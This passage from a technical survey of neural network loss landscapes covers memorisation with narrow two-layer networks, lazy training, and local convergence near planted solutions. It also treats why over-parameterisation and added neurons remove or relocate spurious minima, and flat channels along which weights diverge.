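| Mirrored start, paired outer weights, radius 1,000 | Low at every width |
| Ordinary start, no constraint | High for narrow networks |
| Ordinary start, ball only | High when both the ball and the network are small |

The narrow networks that failed under ordinary training ended at points where the smallest singular value of J was close to zero, as the theory predicts. With the new method, this value stayed clearly above zero.

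The second row suggests that the ball contributed little here, because the mirrored start and the pairing worked without it. Bad minima on the boundary could explain the failures in the last row, but so could the size of the ball, since a small enough ball around an ordinary start contains no perfect fit.

Most of these runs were probably far outside the range of the theorem. At the start, the weighted sums have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so tanh is almost linear over most of their range. J is then close to a matrix of rank 200, which makes s small. By a rough estimate for 20 neurons, s is below 0.04 and the radius that guarantees a perfect fit is below 0.005. The smallest radius tested was 0.1.

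Zhang and colleagues tested memorisation on images by shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They trained one-hidden-layer networks on the shuffled data for 1,000 passes with a radius of 10.

| Width | Training accuracy, ReLU | Training accuracy, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 99.31% | 98.72% |
| 2,048 | 99.84% | 99.27% |

With 3,072 input dimensions, 2n/d is about 33, so even the smaller network has more than 30 times the required width. The paper reports no ordinary training run for comparison, so the result does not show that the new method was necessary.

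The other experiments measure accuracy on new images, which the theorems do not address. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network with ReLU activations, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into 20 broad classes. They applied the constraints to the network's last block and output layer. They reduced the last block from 512 channels to 256, 128 and 64, used radii from 0.01 to 0.1, and averaged the results over five runs. The new method was more accurate than ordinary training at 512 channels. At 64 channels, where the last block has up to 94% fewer parameters, its accuracy came close to that of the full-size network, while ordinary training did worse. All the averages lie between 83% and 87.5%, so the differences are modest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the true labels, the two methods performed similarly, and ordinary training did not fail when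 the last block was narrow.

### Memorisation with about n/d neurons

Other constructions fit n samples with on the order of n/d neurons. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* that 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLU neurons with biases can fit any real labels if no hyperplane contains more than d inputs. For 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, this is 40 neurons.

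The construction extends one that Baum gave in 1988 for neurons with a step activation and binary labels. It is built from pairs of nearly identical neurons with outer weights 1/δ and −1/δ, where δ is small:

(σ((u + δa)·x) − σ(u·x)) / δ ≈ σ′(u·x) a·x.

For ReLU, this expression is a·x on one side of a hyperplane and zero on the other. We can choose a hyperplane that contains d samples and no others. Two such pairs, with biases shifted slightly in opposite directions, produce a function that equals a·x in a thin slab around the hyperplane and zero at every other sample. The vector a must then satisfy the d linear equations a·x_i = y_i, which have a solution. Repeating this for each group of d samples fits the whole dataset.

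When ε is small, the mirrored network of Zhang and colleagues uses similar pairs of nearly equal neurons with large, opposite outer weights. Their theorem locates a perfect fit near a random start and describes the critical points around it, while the explicit construction only shows that a perfect fit exists.

Bubeck and colleagues also study how large a network's total weight must be. This is the sum over neurons of |v_j| times the length of the hidden weight vector, including its bias. It is a better guide than the number of neurons to how well a network can generalise. For some datasets, every network that fits even half of the squared labels needs a total weight of order √n. On random data, the explicit construction needs a total weight of at least order n²/√d. Ignoring constants, these totals are 32 and 100,000 in the example.

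They give two further constructions that add neurons step by step, each time fitting part of the remaining error. The first uses tangent-kernel features and, for nearly orthogonal inputs, reduces the squared error to a fraction α of its initial value with about (n/d) log(1/α) neurons, up to a further logarithmic factor. Its total weight is of order n^(3/2) or more. The second reduces the total weight to order √n, up to logarithmic factors, but needs about (n/d) log(1/α)/α neurons. Zhang and colleagues compare their width only with that of the second construction, which is roughly n²/d neurons for α = 1/n. The tangent-kernel construction needs only about (n/d) log n neurons for the same accuracy.

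Lower bounds on network size also depend on how large the weights can be. Montanari and Zhong point out that a specially chosen "sawlike" activation lets a fixed number of neurons fit any number of generic samples to a given accuracy. But if the weights are bounded and the network must classify with a margin, md must be at least of order n, up to logarithmic factors.

Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can memorise with a width near n/d. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, the labels are random signs, and n = d^p for a fixed p > 1. The network starts from the same kind of mirrored pairs, but with outer weights B and −B for a large B. With a width of n/d times a logarithmic factor, training correctly classifies all but an arbitrarily small fixed fraction of the samples.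 The result covers ReLU and most other non-linear activations. According to Bubeck and colleagues, this paper and its follow-up, *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks* (2020), show that gradient descent works at the optimal order of width for random data.

Zhang and colleagues object that the logarithmic factor in Daniely's bound has an exponent proportional to log n/log d, so for a fixed input dimension the bound grows faster than any power of n. Daniely's assumption n = d^p, however, keeps the exponent fixed. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues calculate 58 billion neurons from Daniely's bound and 33 from their own theorem. The simplified version of Daniely's bound that they print, which drops the constants in the exponent, gives only about 380. Both figures for Daniely's bound are upper bounds from a proof, not measurements of how many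 neurons are needed.

| Result | Neurons | Activation | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2n/d | Analytic | Generic inputs, any labels | Perfect fit near the start, low loss at every KKT point |
| Bubeck and colleagues, explicit | 4⌈n/d⌉ | ReLU | Generic inputs, any labels | Perfect fit exists |
| Bubeck and colleagues, tangent kernel | About (n/d) log(1/α) | ReLU | Nearly orthogonal inputs, any labels | Stepwise construction reaches error α |
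| Daniely | n/d times a logarithmic factor | Most non-linear | Random inputs and signs | Stochastic gradient descent memorises |

### Is this lazy training?

Reviewers objected that the hidden weights hardly move, as in lazy training. In lazy training, the network follows nearly the same path as its linear approximation around the initial weights and so learns no new features. Zhang and colleagues replied that small movements do not imply lazy training. They added that a linearised narrow network cannot fit arbitrary labels, because Φ does not have rank n, and that the hidden weights in their network have to move.

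The argument about Φ applies to a network whose hidden weights are frozen, but not to a linearised one, because linearising in the hidden weights replaces Φ with J, which has rank n under the paper's assumptions. Daniely's proof also shows that narrow networks can memorise in the lazy regime. With large enough B and a step size divided by B², training the network gives almost the same expected loss as training its linear approximation.

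For small ε, the objection is largely correct about the network that training produces. Its outputs are close to

Σ_j v_j σ′(w_j⁰·x) (Δ_j − Δ_{j+m/2})·x,

where Δ_j is the displacement of neuron j's hidden weights. This is a linear combination of features fixed at the start. If the outer weights are of order 1/ε, the error of the approximation is of order ε. The path of training can still differ from lazy training, because the outer weights may grow by a large factor on the way. With the larger balls in the experiments, the features themselves may change as well.

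### ReLU, depth and convergence

The theorems exclude ReLU because the proof that J has full rank requires an analytic activation. Zhang and colleagues expect the rank result to hold for narrow ReLU networks but say they lack the technique to prove it. The rest of the argument is simpler for ReLU. In a ball that stays within one activation region, the outputs are exactly linear in the hidden weights, so c = 0, and every KKT point is a perfect fit if J has rank n. Karhadkar and colleagues later showed that most activation patterns give full rank, but for inputs of moderate dimension they did not prove this for the patterns that actually occur.

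For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues apply the mirrored start to the last two layers of weights and treat the outputs of the earlier layers as inputs. A perfect fit still exists if the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers is at least 2n and the earlier layers do not become wider. For 1,000 samples, 46 neurons in each of the two layers are enough. The product condition alone would allow 45, but the last hidden layer needs an even number. The theorem on KKT points does not carry over, because training the earlier layers changes the inputs to the last ones.

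The main gap is that nobody has proved that projected gradient descent reaches a KKT point of this problem. Zhang and colleagues expect it to under mild conditions and leave the proof to future work. One difficulty is that the outer weights have no upper limit, so the theorem does not rule out a run in which they grow without bound. The convergence theorem of Song and colleagues requires of order n^(3/2) weights, whereas this method needs only about 2n hidden weights. The 2023 results by Madden and Thrampoulidis and by Karhadkar and colleagues concern the capacity of narrow networks and the rank of J, and do not provide the missing convergence proof.

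## The landscape near a solution

The constrained method of Zhang and colleagues places a perfect fit next to the starting weights. Other local results assume a perfect fit and describe the weights around it. The region they describe therefore contains a solution, but training from random weights may never enter it.

### The surface of perfect fits

A perfect fit satisfies n equations, f(x_i) = y_i, in p unknown weights, so when p > n one would expect p − n degrees of freedom to remain. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that, for every architecture whose outputs depend smoothly on the weights, the set of perfect fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels.

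Here J includes the derivatives with respect to all p weights. By Sard's theorem, for almost every label vector, J has rank n at every perfect fit. The implicit function theorem then shows that the solutions of the n equations form a surface.

Cooper showed that the surface of perfect fits is not empty if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and the activation is a smoothed ReLU. In a follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects the same to hold at much smaller widths. For one hidden layer, the capacity theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis confirms this. For example, a network with 100 inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 2,040 weights, counting the hidden neurons' biases. For almost all labels on 1,000 samples, the weights that fit perfectly form a 1,040-dimensional surface.

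At a perfect fit the residuals are zero, so the matrix of second derivatives of ½‖f − y‖² is JᵀJ. If J has rank n, this matrix has n positive eigenvalues, and the other p − n are zero. The loss is therefore flat along the surface and cannot be strongly convex, which would require every eigenvalue to exceed some positive constant.

The loss ½(vw − 1)² has two weights and one sample, and it is zero on the curve vw = 1. At (1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalue 2 across the curve and 0 along it. The loss is not convex near this point, because (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) both have zero loss up to rounding, but at their midpoint vw is about 1.009, so the loss is positive. Gradient descent still converges exponentially fast near the curve, because JJᵀ = v² + w² is at least 2 on the curve and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds around it.

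The label 0 is an exception because the perfect fits are then the two lines v = 0 and w = 0, and J is zero where they cross. For any other label, however small, the perfect fits form a hyperbola. Such exceptional labels have measure zero, but they can include labels generated by a planted network narrower than the trained one.

### Planted labels

Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two neurons, two input dimensions and the activation e^z. The network has six weights, and one planted neuron generates the labels. The trained network computes the planted function on all inputs in two cases:

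- Both neurons have the planted hidden weights, and their outer weights add up to the planted one. These points form a line.
- One neuron equals the planted neuron, and the other has outer weight zero and arbitrary hidden weights. These points form two planes, one for each choice of idle neuron.

Other perfect fits may match the planted function only on the samples. On the planes, the idle neuron's hidden weights have no effect, so J has rank at most 4. With four generic samples, J reaches this rank at almost every point of the planes. The perfect fits near such a point form a surface of 6 − 4 = 2 dimensions, so they all lie on the plane. Four samples therefore rule out other perfect fits near these points, although the network has six weights. On the line, J has rank at most 3, so with four or more samples it lacks full rank, and two directions across the line have zero curvature.

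Luo and colleagues prove that, for each such piece, once the number of samples exceeds a threshold, some open region around the piece contains no other perfect fits. If the trained network has more neurons than the planted one, this threshold is below the number of weights. Gradient flow that starts close enough to the piece can then recover the planted function even though the network is overparameterised. The theorem excludes the sigmoid and tanh activations but covers almost every horizontal shift of them.

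With unlimited data, a network fits perfectly only if it equals the planted function everywhere. For smooth activations that meet a technical condition, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes these solutions as a connected union of flat pieces, each of dimension at least m − r, when the network's width m exceeds the planted width r. When m = r, the solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons.

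### Starting close to the planted weights

Besides their global theorem for quadratic activations, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove a local theorem for other smooth activations. It makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and a planted network with the same number of neurons, m ≥ d, generates the labels.
- The activation has bounded first and second derivatives. Its average slope over Gaussian arguments is either zero at every variance or at none, and so is its average curvature. Softplus, sigmoid and tanh qualify.
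- The number of samples n lies between d and c₀(s_min⁴/s_max⁸)d², where s_min and s_max are the extreme singular values of the planted hidden weight matrix W*, and c₀ is a small constant.
- The starting matrix W⁰ satisfies ‖W⁰ − W*‖ ≤ C₀(s_min³/s_max) · d^2.5/(n^1.5 m), and each outer weight starts within 1/√m times this radius of its planted value.

With high probability, gradient descent on both layers with step size α ≤ 1/(C(s_max² + 1)m) then multiplies the training loss by at most 1 − cαd/n at each step. The constants c, C and C₀ are unspecified.

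For d = m = 100, n = 1,000 and orthonormal planted weight vectors, both singular values are 1 and the radius is

C₀ · 10⁵/(31,623 · 100) ≈ 0.03C₀.

The planted matrix has norm 10, and a random orthonormal matrix is typically about 14 away from it. The example also requires c₀ to be at least 0.1, which the theorem does not guarantee. At the largest allowed step size, each step is guaranteed to remove only 0.0005c/C of the loss.

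The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality gives this rate when the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is of order d. The theorem bounds only the training loss, although Soltanolkotabi and colleagues describe the result as convergence to the planted network. With 10,100 weights and 1,000 samples, the perfect fits near the planted weights form a 9,100-dimensional surface, and training may end anywhere on it.

In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did not need to start near the planted weights. The experiments used 100 samples, 10 input dimensions and a sharpened softplus, with 10 planted networks at each width and 10 random starts per network. At widths of 13 neurons or more, every minimum that gradient descent found was global. The small radius is therefore probably due more to the method of proof than to the landscape.

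### How extra neurons change the curvature

The full-rank argument does not apply to the expected loss. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) examined the curvature directly in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. They used the same ReLU setting as Safran and Shamir, with orthonormal planted vectors.

If m = r, there are r! isolated solutions, one for each ordering of the planted neurons. At each of them, the second-derivative matrix has eigenvalues of at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, so the loss is strongly convex nearby. With even one extra neuron, this is no longer true, because parallel neurons can split a planted neuron between them in any proportion and the solutions form a continuum. Every neighbourhood of a solution without zero neurons then contains points with negative curvature, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality fails there too.

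One planted neuron u of length 1 and two trained neurons show why the inequality fails. Let e be a unit vector perpendicular to u, and set w_1 = u/2 + εe and w_2 = u/2 − εe. The two vectors still add up to u, and the network's error is

max(0, ε|e·x| − ½|u·x|).

The error is non-zero only in a thin wedge around the hyperplane u·x = 0. The size of the error there and the probability of the wedge are both of order ε, so the expected loss is of order ε³ (about 4ε³/(3π)). The gradient is of order ε². The ratio of the squared gradient norm to the loss is therefore of order ε and tends to zero with ε, but the inequality requires this ratio to stay above a positive constant.

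This also slows training. Under gradient flow, ε shrinks at the rate 2ε²/π, so ε falls like 1/t and the loss falls like 1/t³. A single trained neuron at u + εe has a larger loss, about ε²/4, but that loss falls like e^(−t).

Such directions are rare. Safran and colleagues consider solutions that split each planted neuron into a group of identical neurons, with the same number in every group, and they move each neuron perpendicular to its weight vector. Up to a small error term, the loss curves upwards along the line back to the solution unless the displacements within every group sum to zero. They also prove that gradient descent with added noise converges when started near such a solution, but only under a stronger version of this property, which they checked numerically.

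Adding a neuron by splitting an existing one can turn a spurious minimum into a saddle. The theorem mentioned earlier proves this when m ≤ r and the lengths of the weight vectors add up to at most r. Safran and colleagues ran gradient descent with m = r for every width from 6 to 100. All the minima they found met these conditions, and splitting any one neuron would have turned the minimum into a saddle. The theorem does not cover minima that first appear at the larger width, such as some of those in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*.

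### Convergence from a low loss

A weaker inequality survives the extra neurons. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, proved that for any m ≥ r there is a threshold ε₀ such that

‖∇L‖ ≥ κL wherever L ≤ ε₀.

The threshold ε₀ is polynomial in the smallest angle between planted vectors, in 1/r and in bounds on their lengths. Neither ε₀ nor κ depends on m. From any start with loss below ε₀, gradient descent with a small enough step size η reaches loss ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/(εη). The region includes every point with loss below ε₀, so it surrounds every solution, and any spurious minimum must have a loss above ε₀.

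The proof has three steps.

1. The activation is |z|, so each planted neuron has a kink along a hyperplane. Neurons with other directions are linear near most of that hyperplane and cannot reproduce the kink. A low loss therefore requires a trained neuron within an angle of order L^(1/3) of each planted one.
2. The trained neurons closest to each planted neuron must add up to nearly that neuron.
3. Moving the nearby neurons towards their share of the planted neuron, and the others towards zero, then lowers the loss at a rate of at least L. Dividing by the length of this move gives the bound on the gradient.

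The network differs from an ordinary one in two ways. Each neuron's outer weight equals the length ‖w_j‖ of its weight vector, which keeps the outer weights non-negative and the loss smooth. The activation is |z| instead of ReLU, because ReLU neurons can fit perfectly while pointing in the wrong directions. For instance, if the planted vectors add up to zero, reversing all of them leaves the function unchanged, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z.

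The skip-connection theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues applies to planted vectors in a plane and requires neither a low loss nor a minimum angle between them. Its proof reduces the problem to the activation |z|. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, whereas the theorem of Zhou and colleagues gives one and also covers planted vectors outside a plane.

### Does training reach the region?

These theorems assume a start near the solution. That is a nearly decisive objection to the one that requires weights within a radius of 0.03C₀, since nobody can deliberately choose weights that close to an unknown matrix. A threshold on the loss is easier to defend because one can estimate the loss during training. Once the loss is below ε₀, the theorem describes the rest of the run, however the weights got there.

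Reaching the threshold can still require many neurons. Zhou and colleagues draw the neurons' directions at random and fit their lengths by least squares. Apart from smaller factors, this takes (r w_max/√ε₀)^d neurons, where w_max bounds the planted lengths. If the base were 10, ten input dimensions would require ten billion neurons. First estimating the subspace spanned by the planted vectors reduces the exponent from d to r.

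One can also try to prove that ordinary training enters the region, but it does not always do so. In the simulations described earlier, with 17 planted and 17 trained ReLU neurons, most random starts ended at spurious minima, so no such proof could cover those starts.

Xu and Du (2023) completed such a proof in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, for one planted ReLU neuron and any number m ≥ 2 of trained neurons. The outer weights are fixed at 1 and the inputs are Gaussian. Training starts from very small random weights and passes through three phases.

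1. The neurons turn towards the planted direction while they are still short.
2. They grow at similar rates, and their sum approaches the planted vector exponentially fast until the remaining angles limit the error.
3. A local bound takes over, and after T further steps the loss is at most of order 1/T³.

For the last phase, Xu and Du strengthened the gradient bound of Zhou and colleagues from order L to order L^(2/3). The earlier bound gives a loss of order 1/T and gradients whose sum can diverge, so the neurons could shrink to zero length, where the loss is not smooth. The new bound gives gradients of order 1/T², whose sum is finite. For gradient flow, they also proved a matching lower bound on the loss from almost all such starts, so the slow rate of the two-neuron example is typical. Convergence is exponential with one trained neuron.

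The proof connects the phases only when the starting weights are extremely small, with a standard deviation of order m^(−4226)/√d. For two neurons this is about 10^(−1272), far below the smallest positive number that double precision can represent. Simulations with a standard deviation of 0.1 approached the same 1/T³ rate, so the result probably also holds for ordinary starting weights, which the proof does not cover.

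Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, follow the whole training path of two neurons learning two planted ones, again with Gaussian inputs and small starting weights. They show that every critical point with two non-zero trained neurons is a global minimum or a saddle. Gradient flow first brings both trained neurons close to a saddle on the bisector of the planted directions. It then leaves the saddle, and each trained neuron aligns with a different planted one.

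For larger planted networks, *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) extends the local theorem to ReLU neurons with outer weights of both signs. The extension assumes that the planted vectors u_k are well separated and span a subspace of low dimension q, and that the sum of a_k u_k u_kᵀ, where a_k are the planted outer weights, has full rank on that subspace. With both signs, two trained neurons can cancel each other and have any size without affecting the output. The method therefore adds weight decay to shrink such pairs, then gradually reduces the decay to zero.

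Zhou and Ge's algorithm also has three stages. After they remove the constant and linear parts of the labels, a single gradient step moves the hidden weights close to the planted subspace. Solving a convex problem for the outer weights then brings the loss below the local threshold, and gradient descent on both layers finishes the training. The required width grows exponentially with q but does not depend on the final accuracy. The convex stage replaces the middle phase of ordinary training, and Zhou and Ge describe proving that this phase converges when both layers train together as an open problem.

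## From landscape results to the behaviour of training

Suppose that a loss has no spurious local minima. The conclusion that gradient descent finds a global minimum still requires three premises:

- The weights stay bounded, so that they have somewhere to converge.
- Training does not end at a saddle.
- Progress is fast enough to reach a low loss in a realistic number of steps.

### Testing the premises on linear networks

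Landscape papers often leave out the first premise, as Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019) point out in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*. Every limit point of gradient descent is a critical point by classical theorems, but a run that diverges may have no limit point. Their example is the three-layer linear loss (xyz − 1)², which decreases towards 1 along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k) as k grows, as described earlier.

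However, gradient flow cannot follow this path. The squares of all three weights change at the same rate, 4(1 − xyz)xyz, so the flow keeps y² − x² constant, whereas this difference grows without limit along the path. If one weight diverged, the other two would diverge too, and the loss would grow. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the weights stay bounded in every run.

The flow starting at the path's fourth point, (−0.25, 2, 0.25), ends at the saddle (0, 1.98, 0) with loss 1, because x and z have equal size and shrink to zero together. If the flow starts at (−0.24, 2, 0.25) instead, x reaches zero first and changes sign, and the loss then falls to 0. Almost every starting point leads to a global minimum in this way, so a decreasing path to infinity leaves a gap in the proof but need not obstruct training.

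The second premise is easiest to establish when all saddles are strict, because noisy gradient descent can escape them. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that escaping saddles of fourth or higher order is NP-hard in the worst case. The loss (1 − x_1x_2⋯x_L)² of a linear network with L layers has such a saddle at the origin when L is at least 4. Gradient flow still escapes it from almost every nearby starting point, but may take very long. If all weights start at 0.1, halving the loss takes about 0.9 units of time with two layers, 4.4 with three and 6 million with ten. The third premise can therefore fail even when the first two hold.

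### Training can fail without bad basins

Wide networks have no bad basins, but they can have flat spurious minima. Whether training ends at one therefore depends on the starting weights. The quadratic neuron with loss (1 − v w²)² has neither bad basins nor spurious valleys. Gradient flow keeps 2v² − w² constant, so v² and w² rise and fall together.

If v starts negative, both squares shrink at first. What happens next depends on which weight would reach zero first.

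- If |w| < √2|v|, v stays negative and w tends to zero. The run ends at a spurious minimum with loss 1.
- If |w| > √2|v|, v passes through zero and becomes positive. The loss then falls to 0.

The starting points from which training fails form a wedge that extends arctan √2, or about 55 degrees, to each side of the negative v-axis. If the initial v and w are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, training fails with probability arctan(√2)/π, or about 30%.

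Adding neurons makes failure much rarer. With m quadratic neurons and the same sample, 2v_j² − w_j² stays constant during training for each neuron, and training fails only if every neuron starts in the wedge. The probability of this is about 0.304^m, which is 9% for two neurons, 0.3% for five and seven in a million for ten. Spurious minima exist at every width, and training converges to them from a region of positive volume, but random starts seldom fall in that region when there are several neurons.

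Sun and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds generally. Informally, if the network has order n weights, the inputs are generic, and gradient descent uses a suitable constant step size and a standard random start, then the loss becomes small with high probability. The constant in "order n" matters, because the ReLU neuron with d orthogonal inputs has one hidden weight per sample, yet training succeeds from only a fraction 2^(−d) of starts. Small changes to the inputs preserve its spurious minima, so assuming generic inputs does not exclude this case.

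They also suggest that noise helps, because training with noise resembles gradient descent on a smoothed loss. The quadratic neuron supports this. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation s perturbs w, the average loss at w = 0 is

1 − 2s²v + 3s⁴v².

The smoothed loss decreases as v increases for every negative v, so smoothing turns the plateau of spurious minima into a slope. The noise has to be added deliberately here because stochastic gradient descent is not random on a training set of one sample.

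### Escape proofs and avoidance proofs

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to prove convergence to a global minimum. An escape proof shows that training gets away from bad points from almost every start. It combines a global landscape result, that there are no spurious minima and all saddles are strict, with a general theorem on noisy gradient descent. An avoidance proof shows that training from most starts never enters a bad region. It can use a local landscape result if it also shows that the weights stay in the region where the result holds.

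Gradient flow on the quadratic neurons above fails from a set of initialisations that has positive probability, so no escape proof is possible. An avoidance proof can still show that gradient flow succeeds with probability 1 − 0.304^m.

The theorem on quadratic networks with fixed outer weights of both signs supplies only the landscape part of a proof that training escapes saddles. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues note that it gives no explicit convergence guarantee, because it does not bound how negative the curvature at the saddles is. They obtain a bound for planted networks with Gaussian inputs, more than d neurons, equal outer weights, and between order d log d and order d² samples. This bound covers every point where the gradient has norm at most ε_g and the matrix of second derivatives has no eigenvalue below −ε_H.

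For d = 100, outer weights of 1 and orthonormal planted weight vectors, the loss at such a point, averaged over samples, is at most about

37ε_g + 50ε_H

when ε_g is small. Gradient descent with random perturbations finds such a point in a time polynomial in 1/ε_g and 1/ε_H. The theorem guarantees this bound with probability at least 1 − 8/d − 12de^(−γd), where γ is an unspecified positive constant. In this example, the guaranteed probability is therefore somewhat below 92%.

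The tangent-kernel proofs for very wide networks are avoidance proofs, because they show that the weights stay where J has full rank throughout training. For narrow networks with general activations, the landscape half of such a proof holds near suitable starting weights, but nobody has shown that unconstrained training stays near them.

### Adding a neuron and a regulariser

Another approach is to change the loss until it has no spurious minima. In *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) do this for binary classification with a network of any size or architecture. They add one exponential neuron that connects the input directly to the output,

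f(x) + a e^(u·x + b),

and a penalty λa²/2. They assume that the original network can classify every sample correctly and that the loss function is of a smoothed hinge type. Every local minimum of the modified loss is then global, the added neuron is inactive there, and the remaining weights minimise the original loss.

For distinct inputs, a short proof runs as follows.

1. Let g be the derivative of the unpenalised loss with respect to a. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to a gives g + λa = 0, and the one with respect to b gives ag = 0. Together they imply λa² = 0, so a = 0.
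2. With a = 0, changing u does not change the loss. If g were non-zero for some nearby u, a small a of the right sign would lower the loss. At a local minimum, g is therefore zero for all nearby u.
3. As a function of u, g is a weighted sum of the exponentials e^(u·x_i + b). These are linearly independent for distinct inputs, so every weight in the sum is zero. This means that the derivative of the loss function is zero on every sample, which for these loss functions happens only at their minimum.

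The penalty is necessary for the first step. Without it, some datasets still produce spurious minima even with the exponential neuron.

The theorem does not guarantee that a local minimum exists. For the logistic loss with distinct inputs, the proof shows that the modified loss has no local minima, because the derivative of the logistic loss is never zero. This contradicts Sun and colleagues, who restate the theorem for the logistic loss and add that the modified loss has at least one local minimum.

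*Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) extends the result to regression and multi-class classification, using one added neuron per output. It also explains why adding these neurons may not help training. If the original weights are fixed at values that are not globally optimal, the modified loss has no local minimum in the added neurons' weights a, b and u. An algorithm that follows the gradient towards a minimum must then either improve the original weights or send the added neurons' weights to infinity.

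At the quadratic neuron's spurious minimum (v, w) = (−1, 0), the modified loss can take the second route. With the input x = 1, u and b can be merged, which gives

(1 − v w² − a e^b)² + λa².

Since w = 0, the gradient with respect to v and w is zero for any a and b. If b grows and a = e^(−b), the modified loss is λe^(−2b), which tends to zero, but the original network still has loss 1. With two samples, the modified loss itself can approach a positive value. In one of Kawaguchi and Kaelbling's examples, the network outputs 0 on samples with labels 1 and −1, and the modified loss falls from 2 to 1 along a path to infinity.

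They propose monitoring the size of the added weights to detect this failure, but detection may be slow. Under gradient flow in the quadratic example, b grows only like ½ log(4λt), so with λ = 1 it is about 7.6 after a million units of time.

A construction by Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, makes the objection decisive. For any loss L(θ) whose minimum is zero, whether or not it comes from a neural network, they define

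L(θ)(1 + (a e^b − 1)²) + λa².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero again gives a = 0, and then L(θ) = 0, so every critical point of the new loss is a global minimum and there are no saddles either. But the gradient with respect to θ is the old gradient multiplied by a number of at least 1, so gradient flow takes θ along the same path as before, at least as fast. For the quadratic neuron, the construction gives a loss with no spurious minima, but training still fails from the same 30% of starts. The bad minima have moved to infinity, and the boundedness premise now fails.

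A penalty on all the weights can restore this premise. Liang, Sun and Srikant use neurons with activation max(0, z)² and a penalty that grows with the cube of each neuron's weights, so the loss tends to infinity whenever the weights do. For at least n + 1 neurons, distinct inputs and almost all sufficiently small penalty coefficients, every local minimum classifies all training samples correctly. This result concerns training error in wide networks, and it neither shows that the saddles are strict nor bounds the training time. For quadratic neurons, Liang, Sun and Srikant report a similar result at a width of order d, which covers narrow networks.

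### Flat channels to infinity

Ordinary networks without any added neuron can also send weights towards infinity. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) describe how this happens in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*. Two neurons approach the same hidden weights w while their outer weights diverge with opposite signs. If their hidden weights are w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1, and their outer weights are about α/(2ε) and −α/(2ε), then as ε shrinks their joint output approaches

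α(Δ·x) σ′(w·x).

The first term of the limit is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate σ′(w·x). If the outer weights also have a finite sum c, the limit contains a second term, c σ(w·x). The mirrored network of Zhang and colleagues uses the same kind of pair when its ball is small.

Along such a channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε², and its slope in the direction of the outer weights is proportional to ε³. Because ε is inversely proportional to the outer weights, this scaling implies that the weights grow like the fourth root of training time, so a tenfold increase takes about 10,000 times as long. A training run in such a channel is hard to distinguish from one that has stopped at a flat minimum.

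Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from standard random starts, using accurate numerical solvers for gradient flow. They varied the activation, the input dimension, the width and the depth. They counted a run as ending in a channel if it met three conditions:

- The norm of all the weights exceeded 1,000.
- The hidden weights of two neurons had a cosine distance below 0.001, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction.
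- More than 90% of the size of each late update lay in the directions that belong to the channel.

Channels occurred on all the target functions, and more often on rougher ones. The losses reached in channels were similar to those at finite minima, so training that enters a channel has not necessarily failed. In a two-neuron example with unlimited data, the best possible fit lies at the end of a channel, and no finite weights attain it.

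Finite step sizes stop this progress early. The largest curvature of the loss grows like 1/ε² along the channel, and gradient descent with step size η is stable only while this curvature is below 2/η. The smallest ε it can reach is proportional to √η, so a step size 100 times smaller lets the outer weights grow only about ten times larger. Even with the numerical solvers, 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred without an artificial procedure that jumped ahead along the channel.

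The same researchers looked for the plateaus of spurious local minima that duplicated neurons can create. In networks with two inputs, one to five neurons and no biases, 10% to 30% of training runs ended on such a plateau. With biases, almost none did. How often training ends on these plateaus therefore depends on details of the architecture.

These networks are narrow but not overparameterised. The largest with one hidden layer has 289 weights, and the training set has 10,000 samples. The measurements therefore do not show where training stops when a narrow network has more weights than samples. The 2026 simulations with planted ReLU networks do not show this either, because they concern the expected loss. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, narrow overparameterised networks stopped where J was close to losing rank. But J is rank-deficient at every critical point with positive loss,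 so this does not distinguish a spurious minimum from a saddle.

### What training runs reveal about a landscape

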